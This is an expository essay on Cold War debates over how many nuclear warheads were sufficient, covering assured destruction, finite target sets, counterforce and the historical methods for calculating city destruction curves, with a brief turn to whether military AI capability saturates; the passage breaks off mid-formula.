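# Finite Target Sets, the Flat of the Destruction Curve, and Whether Military AI Saturates

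## The question of how many warheads were needed

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to keep the other from attacking. Robert McNamara, who became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, had to tell the President every year how many missiles, submarines and bombers to buy. The Air Force and the Navy asked for far more than he wanted to pay for, and nobody had agreed on a rule for when to stop. His staff eventually argued that a few hundred warheads were enough, provided they reached their targets. This was a claim of sufficiency, meaning that beyond some level, more of a weapon adds nothing worth having, whatever the opponent holds. Armed forces that buy artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question, but it is much less clear that it has an answer.

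### What the services asked for

McNamara and the services disagreed widely from the start about how many missiles to buy. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961) proposed 900 Minutemen, the Air Force's new intercontinental ballistic missiles, in underground silos by the end of fiscal year 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300, also in silos. Counting all long-range missiles on land and in submarines, McNamara proposed 1,887 and the services 3,569. Including bombers, the services' plans would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than the $31.3 billion McNamara recommended.

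Later requests were even higher. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, recalled that in 1962 the leaders of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. He also recalled that McNamara kept asking him what the ceiling was. Both recollections appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) and come from an interview Kaufmann gave in 1996, more than thirty years after the request.

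Until then the Pentagon had aimed to build enough missiles to outstrip the adversary, according to *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the OSD Historical Office's official history of Pentagon weapons buying. By autumn 1961 new intelligence showed that the United States already had a large and growing lead, so staying ahead was no longer a reason to buy any particular number.

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, thought McNamara's cuts were unjustified. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay (1961) objected that an earlier draft of McNamara's paper did not clearly set out the strategy behind its force levels. This was a fair complaint, because how many weapons are enough depends on what they are for.

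### First strike, second strike and two goals

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. A second strike is retaliation by the attacked country with its surviving weapons. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara used "first-strike capability" in the narrow sense of being able to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. Deterrence by retaliation works by denying the opponent that ability. If Soviet leaders expected enough American weapons to survive any attack and destroy their country, they had nothing to gain by attacking.

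In 1961 McNamara chose a force between two extremes. He rejected "minimum deterrence", a force able only to destroy Soviet cities after an attack. He argued that war might begin by accident, and that an ability to hit Soviet military targets would then help limit the damage. He also thought a minimum deterrent would do less to deter Soviet attacks on American allies. He rejected a full first-strike capability because the Soviets could defeat it fairly cheaply, for instance by putting missiles in submarines, and because pursuing it risked an arms race and would use up money that conventional forces needed.

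Over the next few years these considerations became two named goals. *Assured destruction* is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker's society after absorbing its first strike. *Damage limitation* is the ability to reduce the harm an enemy can do to the United States and its allies, partly through defences such as interceptors and shelters, and partly through counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's weapons and military forces. A December 1964 memorandum by McNamara, held by the National Security Archive, assigned part of the missile and bomber force to assured destruction and the rest to damage limitation, so the same type of missile could count towards either goal.

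The two goals have very different implications for how much to buy. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general working at the Pentagon, spent most of a year analysing every kind of program for limiting damage. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at less expense. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), credits this finding with shifting policy towards a secure second strike. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Assured Destruction*, date the shift to 1963, call it abrupt, and add that damage limitation had been confusing the message of deterrence. These explanations are compatible. If the opponent can cancel each purchase for less than it cost, a planner pursuing damage limitation has no point at which to stop buying.

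Assured destruction did offer such a point, once someone specified how much destruction was enough. The standard became the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet Union's people and destroy 50 percent of its industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject, quoting two former Pentagon analysts, describes this standard as a judgment by the Secretary of Defense. A later section examines where the percentages came from.

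### Why planners counted delivered warheads

A second strike uses only the weapons that are left, so the number a country owns is a poor guide to what it can do. Planners worked instead with delivered warheads: those that survive the attack, work properly, get past the defences and explode on their targets. The calculation is a multiplication:

delivered warheads = inventory × survival × reliability × penetration

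In an illustrative force of 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, 600 remain if 60 percent survive the Soviet attack (the percentages are invented). If 80 percent of those launch and fly as designed, 480 reach Soviet defences. If 85 percent of those get through, 408 arrive. Because the factors multiply, raising survival from 60 to 90 percent would bring the total to 612, the same number the country would get by buying 500 more missiles and keeping survival at 60 percent.

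Estimates of how many warheads were needed varied widely. McNamara assumed in 1961 that the war would begin with a well-planned Soviet attack on American forces in their normal peacetime state. He left out cases in which the United States struck first or had time to prepare, because he was testing whether the force was adequate under bad conditions. He ran the calculation with optimistic, median and pessimistic factors for his own force and for the one the services wanted.

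| End of fiscal year 1967 | McNamara's force | Services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on alert | 4,180 | 5,890 |
| Delivered, optimistic case | 3,028 | 4,578 |
| Delivered, median case | 1,508 | 3,826 |
| Delivered, pessimistic case | 638 | 1,912 |
| Urban-industrial floor space destroyed, median case | 79% | 79% |
| Nuclear storage and production sites destroyed, median case | 46% | 79% |
| Hardened missile sites destroyed, median case | 7% | 25% |

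The share of alert weapons in McNamara's force that would reach their targets ranges from 15 percent in the pessimistic case to 72 percent in the optimistic one. Uncertainty about survival and penetration therefore mattered more than the dispute over how many weapons to buy.

McNamara concluded from these results that the services' extra weapons ran into "strongly diminishing returns" and destroyed very little more. His table supports this for cities, where the services' force delivered two and a half times as many weapons in the median case and destroyed the same share of urban floor space. Planners probably covered the cities first under both plans and sent the extra weapons elsewhere, so the match doesn't by itself show how damage to cities changes with more warheads. For military targets, his conclusion is hard to square with his own numbers. The services' force destroyed many more of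 the nuclear storage sites and more than three times the share of hardened missile sites. The gaps were wider still in the pessimistic case, where the services' force destroyed 97 percent of unprotected Soviet intercontinental missile sites and the smaller force destroyed 43 percent. The value of the extra $10 billion therefore depended on how much destroying those military targets mattered.

The inputs were also open to dispute. LeMay complained that the earlier draft overstated how many weapons the alert bombers would carry, which would make the American force look stronger than it was. He also complained that it seriously exaggerated how well future Soviet missiles could destroy American ones, which would make the force look weaker.

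Counting this way changed which weapons looked cheap. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload, the weight a missile carries to its target. Payload in the inventory cost $4.5 million for the Minuteman II and $14.2 million for the submarine-launched Polaris. When he counted only payload that was reliable and had survived a heavy Soviet attack, the cost rose to $62.0 million for the Minuteman and $31.8 million for the Polaris. The Polaris figure stayed the same however heavy the attack, because the calculation treated submarines at sea as safe from it.

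In 1967 McNamara said that American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. So about 18 percent of the alert weapons had to get through to do that much damage. Analysts compared forces with warheads of different sizes by converting them to equivalent megatons, which measure the area that blast destroys.

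### Systems analysis and its limits

The people who made these calculations called their method systems analysis. It means stating a goal, listing the ways of reaching it, and comparing the cost and results of each under assumptions that anyone can inspect. The "Whiz Kids", the young civilians who brought the method to the Pentagon, applied it to decisions that the services and Congress had usually settled by intuition and bargaining. Many of them, including the economist Alain Enthoven, who arrived in 1961, came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. Charles Hitch headed the systems analysis office in its early years, and Enthoven ran it from 1965 to 1969 as Assistant Secretary of Defense, then a new post.

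Enthoven explained the reasoning in an interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. The Air Force wanted the B-70, a bomber that would fly higher and faster than its predecessors. Enthoven and his colleagues asked how many B-70s would survive a Soviet attack. Bombers sat on a few bases, where missiles could destroy them together. Polaris submarines were safe from surprise attack, and the Soviets would need several missiles to destroy one Minuteman in its silo, so the B-70 lost the comparison. Enthoven also described how to judge how much was enough, by plotting targets destroyed against dollars spent and looking at how many more targets the last dollars would destroy.

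Such a plot leaves open how much destruction to aim for and how sure to be of achieving it. Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's White House staff, asked in an October 1963 comment that the State Department later published, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" The Pentagon was by then asking for 1,200 Minutemen on grounds of assured destruction. Kaysen replied that with small changes of emphasis the same arguments would justify 950. Under expected conditions the larger force would kill 71 percent of the Soviet population and the smaller one 68 percent, a difference he thought clearly did not justify the increase. Under pessimistic conditions the figures were 30 and 25 percent, and he was less sure.

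He also calculated how unlikely the pessimistic case was, since it required six separate pieces of bad luck. Even if each had a 50 percent chance, the probability of all six was one in 64, or less than 2 percent. That calculation treats the six as independent, which favours his argument, since a Soviet government that spent heavily on missile defence might well also have built more and better missiles. Still, he had found the weakness in the Pentagon's case, because the choice between 950 and 1,200 depended almost entirely on how much to insure against an improbable combination of events.

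Kaysen also noticed that the Pentagon had justified its missile force mainly by counterforce in 1961, by damage limitation in 1962, and by assured destruction in 1963, yet the planned total stayed near 2,000 missiles while the list of Soviet targets shrank from 1,775 to 1,540. He suggested that McNamara may have settled on the smallest numbers the services would accept. The budget director, Kermit Gordon (1963), told the new President in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that McNamara's analysis made the need for Minutemen beyond 950 questionable. The OSD Historical Office records that McNamara levelled the Minuteman force off at 1,000 in 1964.

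### The same question about AI

Asking whether military AI can reach a point of sufficiency requires a distinction between capability and value, like the one between warheads in inventory and warheads delivered. *AI capability* is what a system can do, such as recognise vehicles in drone footage, find flaws in software or plan a supply route. Developers can measure it by testing the system on these tasks. *Military value* is what that capability does for a force, such as helping it hit more targets, lose fewer soldiers or make decisions sooner.

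A program's capability can grow without its military value growing. Suppose a program that used to recognise 90 of every 100 enemy vehicles now recognises 99. If the force has only 50 missiles, it may destroy no more vehicles than before, and the improvement then has almost no military value. But if the nine additional vehicles are the air-defence launchers keeping the force's aircraft away, the same improvement could be worth more than everything the program did before. A test score doesn't distinguish these cases, just as the number of missiles in silos didn't show how many would reach their targets.

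The question about military AI is whether, past some level of capability, more adds nothing useful to a force, whatever the opponent has. McNamara's analysts could defend a limit on the number of warheads needed to target cities, but they had much more trouble defending one for missiles, because the Soviets could protect their missiles or build more.

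## What makes a target set finite

Cities differ from missiles because they come close to forming a *finite target set*, a list of targets that meets three conditions:

- The total value on the list is fixed.
- Most of that value sits in a few places.
- The opponent cannot cheaply add targets.

The fixed total value of a country's targets limits the damage an attacker can do, and the concentration of that value determines how quickly the attacker approaches the limit. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of industry, and one delivered warhead destroys any town or city. The first country has 100 towns with one unit each, so destroying half its industry takes 50 warheads. The second has ten cities with 6 units each and 100 towns with 0.4 units each. Nine warheads destroy more than half its industry, but each warhead after the tenth destroys only 0.4 units.

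Any target list is finite, so the attacker's destruction curve eventually levels off. But if the opponent can add targets cheaply, next year's list will be longer and the curve will level off at a higher number of warheads.

### How cities meet the conditions

No government can add millions of people or thousands of factories on demand when its opponent buys missiles. The Soviet population and economy grew during the Cold War, but not in response to American warhead numbers.

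That fixes the physical stock, but deterrence depends on what the opposing leaders would hate to lose. According to *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* (1999), a book chapter arguing for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, American planners believed that Soviet leaders valued their regime more than the lives of millions of ordinary citizens. If they were right, counting cities gave planners a fixed total, but not of what Soviet leaders most feared losing.

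Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, gave an early count of how concentrated the American population was in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), written with Wolfers and colleagues. The United States had 92 cities of 100,000 people or more, and they held about 29 percent of its population. Brodie thought an attacker could ignore most of the places where everyone else lived, because a country loses the ability to defend itself long before it loses all its towns.

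Cities meet the last condition best. Brodie expected an atomic bomb to cost about $1 million once production stabilized, and he considered a billion dollars' worth of damage per bomb a conservative estimate. At a thousand to one, nobody can outbuild the attacker by adding cities. A government could instead spread out its existing people and factories to make them less concentrated, but Brodie thought this would give a country only a relative advantage over one that had done nothing. Evacuation in a crisis might save people, but it would leave the factories where they were.

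The number of targets in a city also depends on how finely planners divide it. A 1956 Strategic Air Command study of the weapons it would need in 1959 listed 179 aim points, or places where planners might want a weapon to explode, for Moscow and 145 for Leningrad. They included power plants, rail yards and a penicillin factory. The study appears in the National Security Archive's *Key Documents on Nuclear Weapons Policy, 1945-1990*. Planners could lengthen the list by dividing Moscow more finely, without making the city worth any more.

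### Brodie's argument in 1946

Brodie reasoned that an attacker would aim at cities because the bomb was too powerful and too scarce to use on anything smaller. Since only a limited number of cities mattered, "diminishing returns would set in early", and returns would drop drastically once the cities of about 100,000 people were gone. In any particular war only a certain number of bombs would be useful, and any more would be "luxury". If 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it would matter little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000.

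He already distinguished the bombs a country needed to deliver from those it needed to own. If 500 bombs on target would eliminate an enemy's industry, a country with 5,000 could lose nine out of every ten and still succeed, at a cost of about $5 billion.

Brodie thought a point of sufficiency existed, but he did not think governments could use it to decide when to stop building bombs. Nobody could determine the critical number precisely in advance, so he called it "poor strategy" to halt production at whatever level a government assumed to be critical. He also expected governments to seek political advantage from having more bombs.

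The argument also depends on retaliation. In the book's next chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie considered two countries that could each strike back after an attack. Having more bombs, or being better prepared to resist them, would make "relatively little difference" to either country, because it would still suffer incalculable destruction. A good chance of retaliation would be enough, even without certainty. He therefore thought the first task of American policy was to make sure the country could retaliate. He also thought a large lead in the vehicles that carried the bombs could still matter, at least up to a certain level.

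Brodie left out dispersed military targets partly because he expected bombs to stay scarce, an expectation that was out of date within fifteen years. According to the National Security Archive, the American stockpile passed 2,400 weapons in 1955 and 12,000 in 1959, and reached 22,229 in 1961. With that many weapons, planners no longer had to choose between cities and other targets.

### The Navy's 232 targets

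In the late 1950s the US Navy turned the idea into a proposal for an actual force. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009) published the internal documents. In January 1957 Admiral Ruthven Libby complained that each side was trying to target every known airfield and atomic facility of the other. He argued that putting American missiles to sea would remove the Soviet military reason to attack the continental United States. A country can shorten its opponent's target list by moving its weapons where nobody can find them.

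In December 1957 a Navy planning group under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson argued for the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". It estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred, so each of the first ten would on average cause three times as many as each of the next ninety. Navy Commander Paul Backus named the policy "finite deterrence" in a paper in early 1959. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, considered about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each a reasonable answer to how much was enough. By his argument the country needed far fewer bombers and land-based missiles, though he did not propose abolishing all of them.

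In early 1960 President Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets and that this was enough to destroy all of Russia. He asked defence officials why the country still needed its other missiles, its bombers and its overseas bases. By his account, they answered that this was "someone else's problem".

Burr quotes the 232 as a number of targets, but Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, a compilation of official estimates, gives it as the number of warheads that Burke thought would destroy the Soviet Union. It adds that he wanted 45 submarines, with 29 always deployed, so that enough would survive an attack. Twenty-nine submarines carry 464 missiles, twice 232. The Navy may therefore have derived the figure partly from the size of its planned fleet, by assuming that half the deployed missiles would fail to destroy their targets, but the match may also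 be a coincidence.

The proposal lost for several reasons, only some of which bear on whether it was right. The Air Force wanted a large missile force to attack Soviet weapons, and its leaders attacked the Navy for giving up on winning a nuclear war. Many politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in missiles. A Pentagon study, which also sharply criticised counterforce, concluded that a minimum deterrent was not a credible enough threat. McNamara rejected the idea in 1961, but came close to it later in the decade when he argued that 400 delivered weapons were enough.

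### Princeton's 2,000 warheads

By 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about 20,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds. In *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* (1985), the Princeton scholars Harold Feiveson, Richard Ullman and Frank von Hippel proposed cutting each side to 2,000. Each country would keep 500 single-warhead missiles on land, 500 on submarines, and 200 bombers carrying a total of 1,000 warheads. Each warhead would have a yield of 100 kilotons.

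They needed far fewer than 2,000 warheads for the cities. They estimated that about 50 equivalent megatons would destroy roughly half the urban area of the Soviet Union, which is about 250 warheads at 0.2 equivalent megatons each. The rest were a safety margin. They calculated that about half the force would survive a first strike, leaving 1,000 warheads, four times as many as the cities required, before any allowance for failures and defences. They also wanted a force large enough that neither side could escape retaliation by secretly doubling its arsenal. And they warned that if cuts went much deeper, it would start to matter again who struck first.

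The proposal would also lower the ratio of warheads to targets. In 1985 the Soviet Union had about 11,300 long- and intermediate-range warheads, and the United States had 2,114 missiles and bombers to carry its own, or 5.3 Soviet warheads for each American missile or bomber. The proposal would reduce that to 1.7. An attacker would have to use more than one warhead to destroy a missile that carried only one, so it would use up its own force faster than it destroyed the opponent's.

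### Why counterforce has no fixed stopping point

Unlike cities, an opponent's weapons do not meet the conditions for a finite target set. Their number is not fixed, because the opponent decides how many to build, and building one more costs about as much as the weapon sent to destroy it, or less.

Suppose two countries have only single-warhead missiles in silos, and each wants two warheads for every silo on the other side. If one country has 100 missiles, the other needs 200, so the first needs 400, and the second needs 800. No pair of numbers above zero satisfies both. Putting several warheads on each missile lets both countries meet their goal, because a missile with ten warheads can attack five silos. But then whichever side fires first can destroy much of the other's force with a fraction of its own, which gives both a reason to fire early in a crisis.

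In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States would have needed 2,796 warheads to aim two at each, and its own land-based intercontinental missiles carried 2,126. Feiveson and colleagues assumed that two warheads per silo would destroy 80 percent of the missiles attacked, so about 280 Soviet missiles would have survived even if the United States had aimed two warheads at every silo. The calculation leaves out missiles at sea.

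Airfields are worse for the planner, because a bomber can use a runway it doesn't normally occupy. While the Navy was making its case for 232, Strategic Air Command's target list included 645 airfields from which Soviet strategic bombers might take off. Its 1956 study had listed more than 1,100 across the Soviet bloc, counting China, Eastern Europe, and bases for fighters and shorter-range aircraft. At the time the Soviet Union kept its Bear bombers, which could reach the United States, at only a handful of bases. The length of the list depended on how widely aircraft could spread out, so it would have been long even if the Soviets had built few bombers.

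The surviving totals are harder to read than one might expect.

| List | Targets | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Air Command study, 1956, "unrestricted" | 3,400 aim points | Soviet bloc, including China | National Security Archive |
| Same study, "restricted" | 1,209 aim points | Soviet bloc, including China | National Security Archive |
| First national war plan, 1960 | 1,050 aim points, 151 of them urban-industrial | Soviet bloc, including China | National Security Archive |
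| Report to Strategic Command, early 1990s | Perhaps 3,000 | Russia alone, with nuclear forces prominent | *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* |

These figures do not show steady growth, because one list counts every eligible target and another counts the aim points of an actual plan. The Pentagon's own count of Soviet targets fell between 1961 and 1963, as Kaysen noticed. The lists are better evidence that military targets always numbered in the many hundreds or thousands, even after the Soviet Union broke up. By contrast, the estimated requirement for McNamara's city standard fell from 200–400 one-megaton explosions in the 1960s to about 100 American warheads in the 1990s, partly because Russia is smaller than the Soviet Union was.

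A target list may also grow with the planner's own stockpile. The National Security Archive infers that the longer of the two 1956 lists was "unrestricted" because it assumed a large supply of bomb material, while the shorter one was limited to a stated amount. The 1960 war plan assigned 3,500 weapons to its 1,050 aim points, an average of more than three each, because planners expected losses and sent several weapons to the most important targets.

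The target categories also stretched. Strategic Air Command's top priority was Soviet "air power", which it defined to include command centres, nuclear storage sites, aircraft factories and fuel depots. Moscow had dozens of such targets, so a planner aiming only at air power could have destroyed the city in the opening phase of the war.

A military target list is still finite, but the planner cannot fix its size alone. An opponent may run out of money or agree to a limit, and the Princeton proposal would have used a treaty to fix the number of missiles on both sides.

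### The sufficiency argument, premise by premise

The argument that a few hundred delivered warheads are enough, whatever the opponent holds, needs five premises:

- The prospect of losing their cities deters leaders.
- A few hundred delivered warheads can destroy the cities of any country.
- At least that many will survive a first strike and get through defences.
- The opponent believes that retaliation might really follow.
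- Extra warheads serve no other purpose worth their cost.

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis became the best-known academic defenders of the conclusion. Waltz argued that comparing numbers makes sense for armies, because armies fight each other and a country with fewer tanks may lose. A missile can destroy a city without defeating the other side's missiles. Jervis argued that neither superpower could protect its people from the other, so neither could turn a lead in numbers into a victory worth having. He thought planners who sought counterforce advantages were applying the habits of conventional war where they no longer worked.

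Critics rarely dispute how few warheads it takes to destroy cities. They attack the other premises.

Amrom Katz, a physicist at RAND, challenged the assumption about survival behind a calculation by Seymour Melman, a Columbia professor, that American forces could destroy the 140 largest Soviet cities 78 times over. In *The Myth of Overkill*, Katz (1964) supposed that a surprise attack struck 90 percent of American forces, that 30 percent of the remainder worked, and that 30 percent of those got past Soviet defences. About one percent of the force would then arrive, reducing Melman's 78 to about two. Katz's percentages were as invented as Melman's, which helps his case by showing how much the result depends on them. He also objected that a president with only this threat could respond to a crisis only by destroying 140 cities.

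Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also deny the survival premise, citing later technology. They argue that accurate warheads have made silos vulnerable and that better sensors are making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find (AI may speed this up, as a later section discusses). If they are right, the number of warheads a country must deliver can stay fixed while the number it must own, or the money it must spend on hiding them, keeps rising with the opponent's efforts.

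In the report to Strategic Command that listed perhaps 3,000 targets, Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, and his co-authors rejected the premise about belief. They argued that a threat to destroy cities is credible only as an answer to an attack on one's own cities, so it cannot protect allies, who would then want nuclear weapons themselves. According to Brookings, they recommended about 5,000 strategic weapons. *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* argues instead that Britain, France and China seem to have been satisfied with the deterrent effect of much smaller forces, and that deterrence only requires an opponent to be unable to rule out retaliation. This argument is stronger for attacks on a nuclear power's own territory than for attacks on its allies, where the evidence is thinner.

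Keith Payne, a strategist who headed the National Institute for Public Policy, rejects two premises in *How Much is Enough?* (Payne, 2010). He disputes that threatening cities deters reliably, arguing that what deters depends on each opponent's values, information and willingness to take risks, so no number of weapons has a predictable deterrent effect. He also disputes that extra weapons have no purpose besides deterrence, because forces must limit damage if deterrence fails.

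Payne's first objection counts against large arsenals as well as small ones, because if nobody can link 100 warheads to deterrence, nobody can link 3,000 to it either. His examples also give little support to large arsenals. He cites a former Indian army chief who said that Pakistan's nuclear weapons stopped India from attacking after the Mumbai killings of 2008, and Pakistan's arsenal was a small fraction of the American one. His standard for an adequate force is the ability to threaten a "wide array of targets potentially important for deterrence", which again leaves the target list with no fixed end.

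His second objection is harder to dismiss. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes a related argument, which Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* quotes and criticises. He argues that a robust force reduces the harm its owner can expect from a nuclear war, which strengthens the owner's resolve in a crisis and gives it bargaining leverage. Both claims assume that destroying some of the opponent's weapons saves a useful number of lives.

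How much counterforce helps an attacker depends on the attacker's own cities, which are also a finite target set. By the Navy's estimate, ten delivered weapons cause a quarter of the casualties that a hundred do. If that held for American cities, a first strike that cut a Soviet retaliation from 1,000 delivered warheads to 500 would save comparatively few people, and even a cut from 100 to ten would leave a quarter of the casualties. Counterforce therefore does little to protect the attacker's population until it is nearly complete. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that in 1985 neither superpower could destroy more than about half of the other's strategic arsenal, and thought that only a hundredfold reduction would even begin to free either from the threat of retaliation. A nearly complete first strike is easier to imagine against a country with a few dozen missiles, and there the argument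 for sufficiency depends most heavily on how well the missiles are hidden.

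## How the city destruction curve was calculated

The claim that a few hundred delivered warheads can destroy any country's cities depends on a *destruction curve*, a graph of the share of population or industry destroyed against the number of warheads delivered. Analysts calculated it in five steps:

- They listed the cities by population and industrial value.
- They worked out how much ground one warhead destroys.
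- They estimated what share of a city one warhead destroys, and what share several destroy together.
- They sent each additional warhead to the place where it would destroy most.
- They added up the damage.

*A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), from the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's senior technical office, is a good example of the method. McNamara's table of results, covered in a later section, may have used different inputs.

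### Listing the cities

A Pentagon analysis group used Soviet population data for 1959 to calculate what up to 900 one-megaton weapons would do to the 306 Soviet cities with more than 50,000 people. Those cities held 58 million people, 58 percent of the urban population but only 28 percent of the total population. Slightly more than half of the Soviet population still lived in the countryside, and the remaining townspeople lived in smaller places. The Soviet Union had about 6,000 centres with 2,000 or more people.

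A simplified example shows how such a list becomes a curve. Suppose a country has 1,000 cities whose sizes follow a rank-size rule, so that the second city is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and the nth is 1/n of its size. Suppose also that one warhead destroys any city completely. The attacker then works down the list, and the share of the urban population destroyed by N warheads is

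(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000)

The bottom sum is about 7.49. With 100 warheads the top sum is 5.19, so the attacker destroys 69 percent of the urban population. With 200 warheads the share is 79 percent, and with 400 it is 88 percent. Each doubling of N adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the top sum, which raises the share by about 9 percentage points.

The real Soviet urban population was less concentrated than the example's, with 58 percent living in the 306 largest cities instead of 84 percent.

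By 1970, according to the study's projections, 53 metropolitan areas would hold more than half of all Americans, while even 500 Soviet cities would hold less than 40 percent of Soviet citizens. But only two Soviet cities, Moscow and Leningrad, covered more than 100 square miles, compared with 62 American urban areas, and Soviet cities were two to three times as densely populated as the main American ones. A Soviet city was therefore easier to destroy with one warhead than an American one, but destroying every Soviet city would leave a larger share of the population alive.

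Soviet industry was much easier to destroy than the Soviet population. The analysts calculated that when an attack grew from killing 5 percent of the population to killing 10 percent, the share of industry destroyed rose from 20 to 50 percent. Once 20 percent of the population was dead, killing another 5 percent destroyed only about 5 percent more of industry. Plotting both kinds of damage against the size of the attack therefore gives two curves, and the one for industry rises sooner.

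### Converting warheads to equivalent megatons

The conversion to equivalent megatons follows from how blast spreads. The distance at which a nuclear blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield. The area inside that distance grows with the square of the distance, and so with the yield raised to the power two-thirds. The formula is therefore:

equivalent megatons = (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

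A one-megaton warhead counts as 1 equivalent megaton, a 100-kiloton warhead as about 0.2, and a ten-megaton warhead as 4.6. Ten 100-kiloton warheads have the same yield as one one-megaton warhead but destroy about twice the area. In their 1985 proposal, Feiveson and colleagues estimated that one 100-kiloton warhead could destroy about 50 square kilometres by blast and fire. Scaling that estimate by equivalent megatons gives about 230 square kilometres for a one-megaton warhead.

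The unit measures the area destroyed, and doubling that area does not necessarily double the deaths. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's analysts compared attacks on American cities using ten-megaton and one-megaton weapons with the same total megatonnage. The smaller weapons would cover more than twice the area but reduce the number of survivors by only about 5 percent of the American population, presumably because the attack had already covered the most crowded areas and much of the extra area was thinly settled. The unit also counts blast that falls outside the city, so it overstates the effect of large warheads on small towns.

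### One warhead, then several, on a city

To turn area into deaths, analysts need to know how much blast pressure kills people. *Damage Limiting* (1964), an earlier study from the same office, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, used 6.5 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure for people without blast shelters. In the crudest calculation, everyone inside the ring where the pressure reaches that level dies and everyone outside lives. A better version uses the pressure that kills half the people exposed to it and lets the chance of dying fall gradually with distance.

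Code 50 was a computer model of nuclear war that the Lambda Corporation built for the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office. To account for aiming errors, it assumed that warheads land in a bell-shaped scatter around the aim point. It also assumed that a city's value falls off from its centre along a bell curve. Hillerman (1971) set out these assumptions in *The Theoretical Basis of the Code 50 Nuclear Exchange Model*, written for the Center for Naval Analyses, which had adapted the program for its own computer.

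Code 50 used one formula for missile silos and another for cities. A silo is a small target that one well-placed warhead can destroy, so the silo formula, called the exponential law, treats each warhead as a separate chance to destroy it. If that chance is 60 percent, the silo has a 40 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of surviving two.

Cities are too large for one warhead to be sure of destroying them, so the model used the square root law. Suppose each warhead destroys a small part of a city whose population density follows a bell curve. The attacker spreads the warheads so that moving one of them from any bombed district to another would kill no more people. The centre gets the most and the outer suburbs get none. Working this through gives

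share surviving = (1 + x) × e^(−x), where x = (r ÷ s) × √n

Here n is the number of warheads, r is the radius within which one warhead kills, and s is the spread (standard deviation) of the population around the centre. The square root appears because quadrupling the number of warheads doubles both the area worth bombing and the density of warheads at the centre.

The difference between the two laws grows with the number of warheads. The table compares them for a city where r equals s, with the exponential law set to give the same result as the other law for the first warhead.

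| Warheads on the city | Killed, square root law | Killed, exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 41% | 46% |
| 4 | 59% | 71% |
| 9 | 80% | 94% |
| 16 | 91% | 99% |

The exponential law assumes that survivors are always equally easy to hit. Under the square root law, they become harder to hit because later warheads fall where fewer people live or where earlier ones have already killed most people.

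Schmidt (1971), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Urban Blast Fatality Calculations*, wrote for the Office of Civil Defense that many studies of nuclear war contained errors because their methods for counting deaths were inconsistent. He noted that the square root law and a computer program that searched for the best aim points were already in use, but nobody had calibrated them adequately. He compared the two on Detroit, Washington and Flint, using as many as 48 five-megaton weapons on Detroit. The program usually came within one percent of the mathematical optimum.

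### Sending the next warhead where it destroys most

Once analysts know what any number of warheads would do to each city, they can decide how many to send to each. The choice depends on *marginal destruction*, the extra damage done by one more delivered warhead. Suppose a country has three cities with 900,000, 400,000 and 150,000 people and, for simplicity, that each warhead kills half of the people still alive in the city it hits.

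| Warhead | City | Killed by this warhead | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Largest | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 2nd | Largest | 225,000 | 675,000 |
| 3rd | Middle | 200,000 | 875,000 |
| 4th | Largest | 112,500 | 987,500 |
| 5th | Middle | 100,000 | 1,087,500 |
| 6th | Smallest | 75,000 | 1,162,500 |

The largest city receives two warheads before the middle one receives any, and the smallest receives none until the sixth. Choosing a target for one warhead at a time works here because each additional warhead on a city does less damage than the previous one. This method can fail when a city has missile defences, because the first few warheads may do no damage.

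Hugh Everett, a physicist best known for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, published a more general method while working at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that a classical technique for finding the best use of a limited resource does not need smooth curves. The idea is to put a price on each warhead, measured here in deaths, and to choose the number n for each city separately so as to maximise

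people killed − price × n

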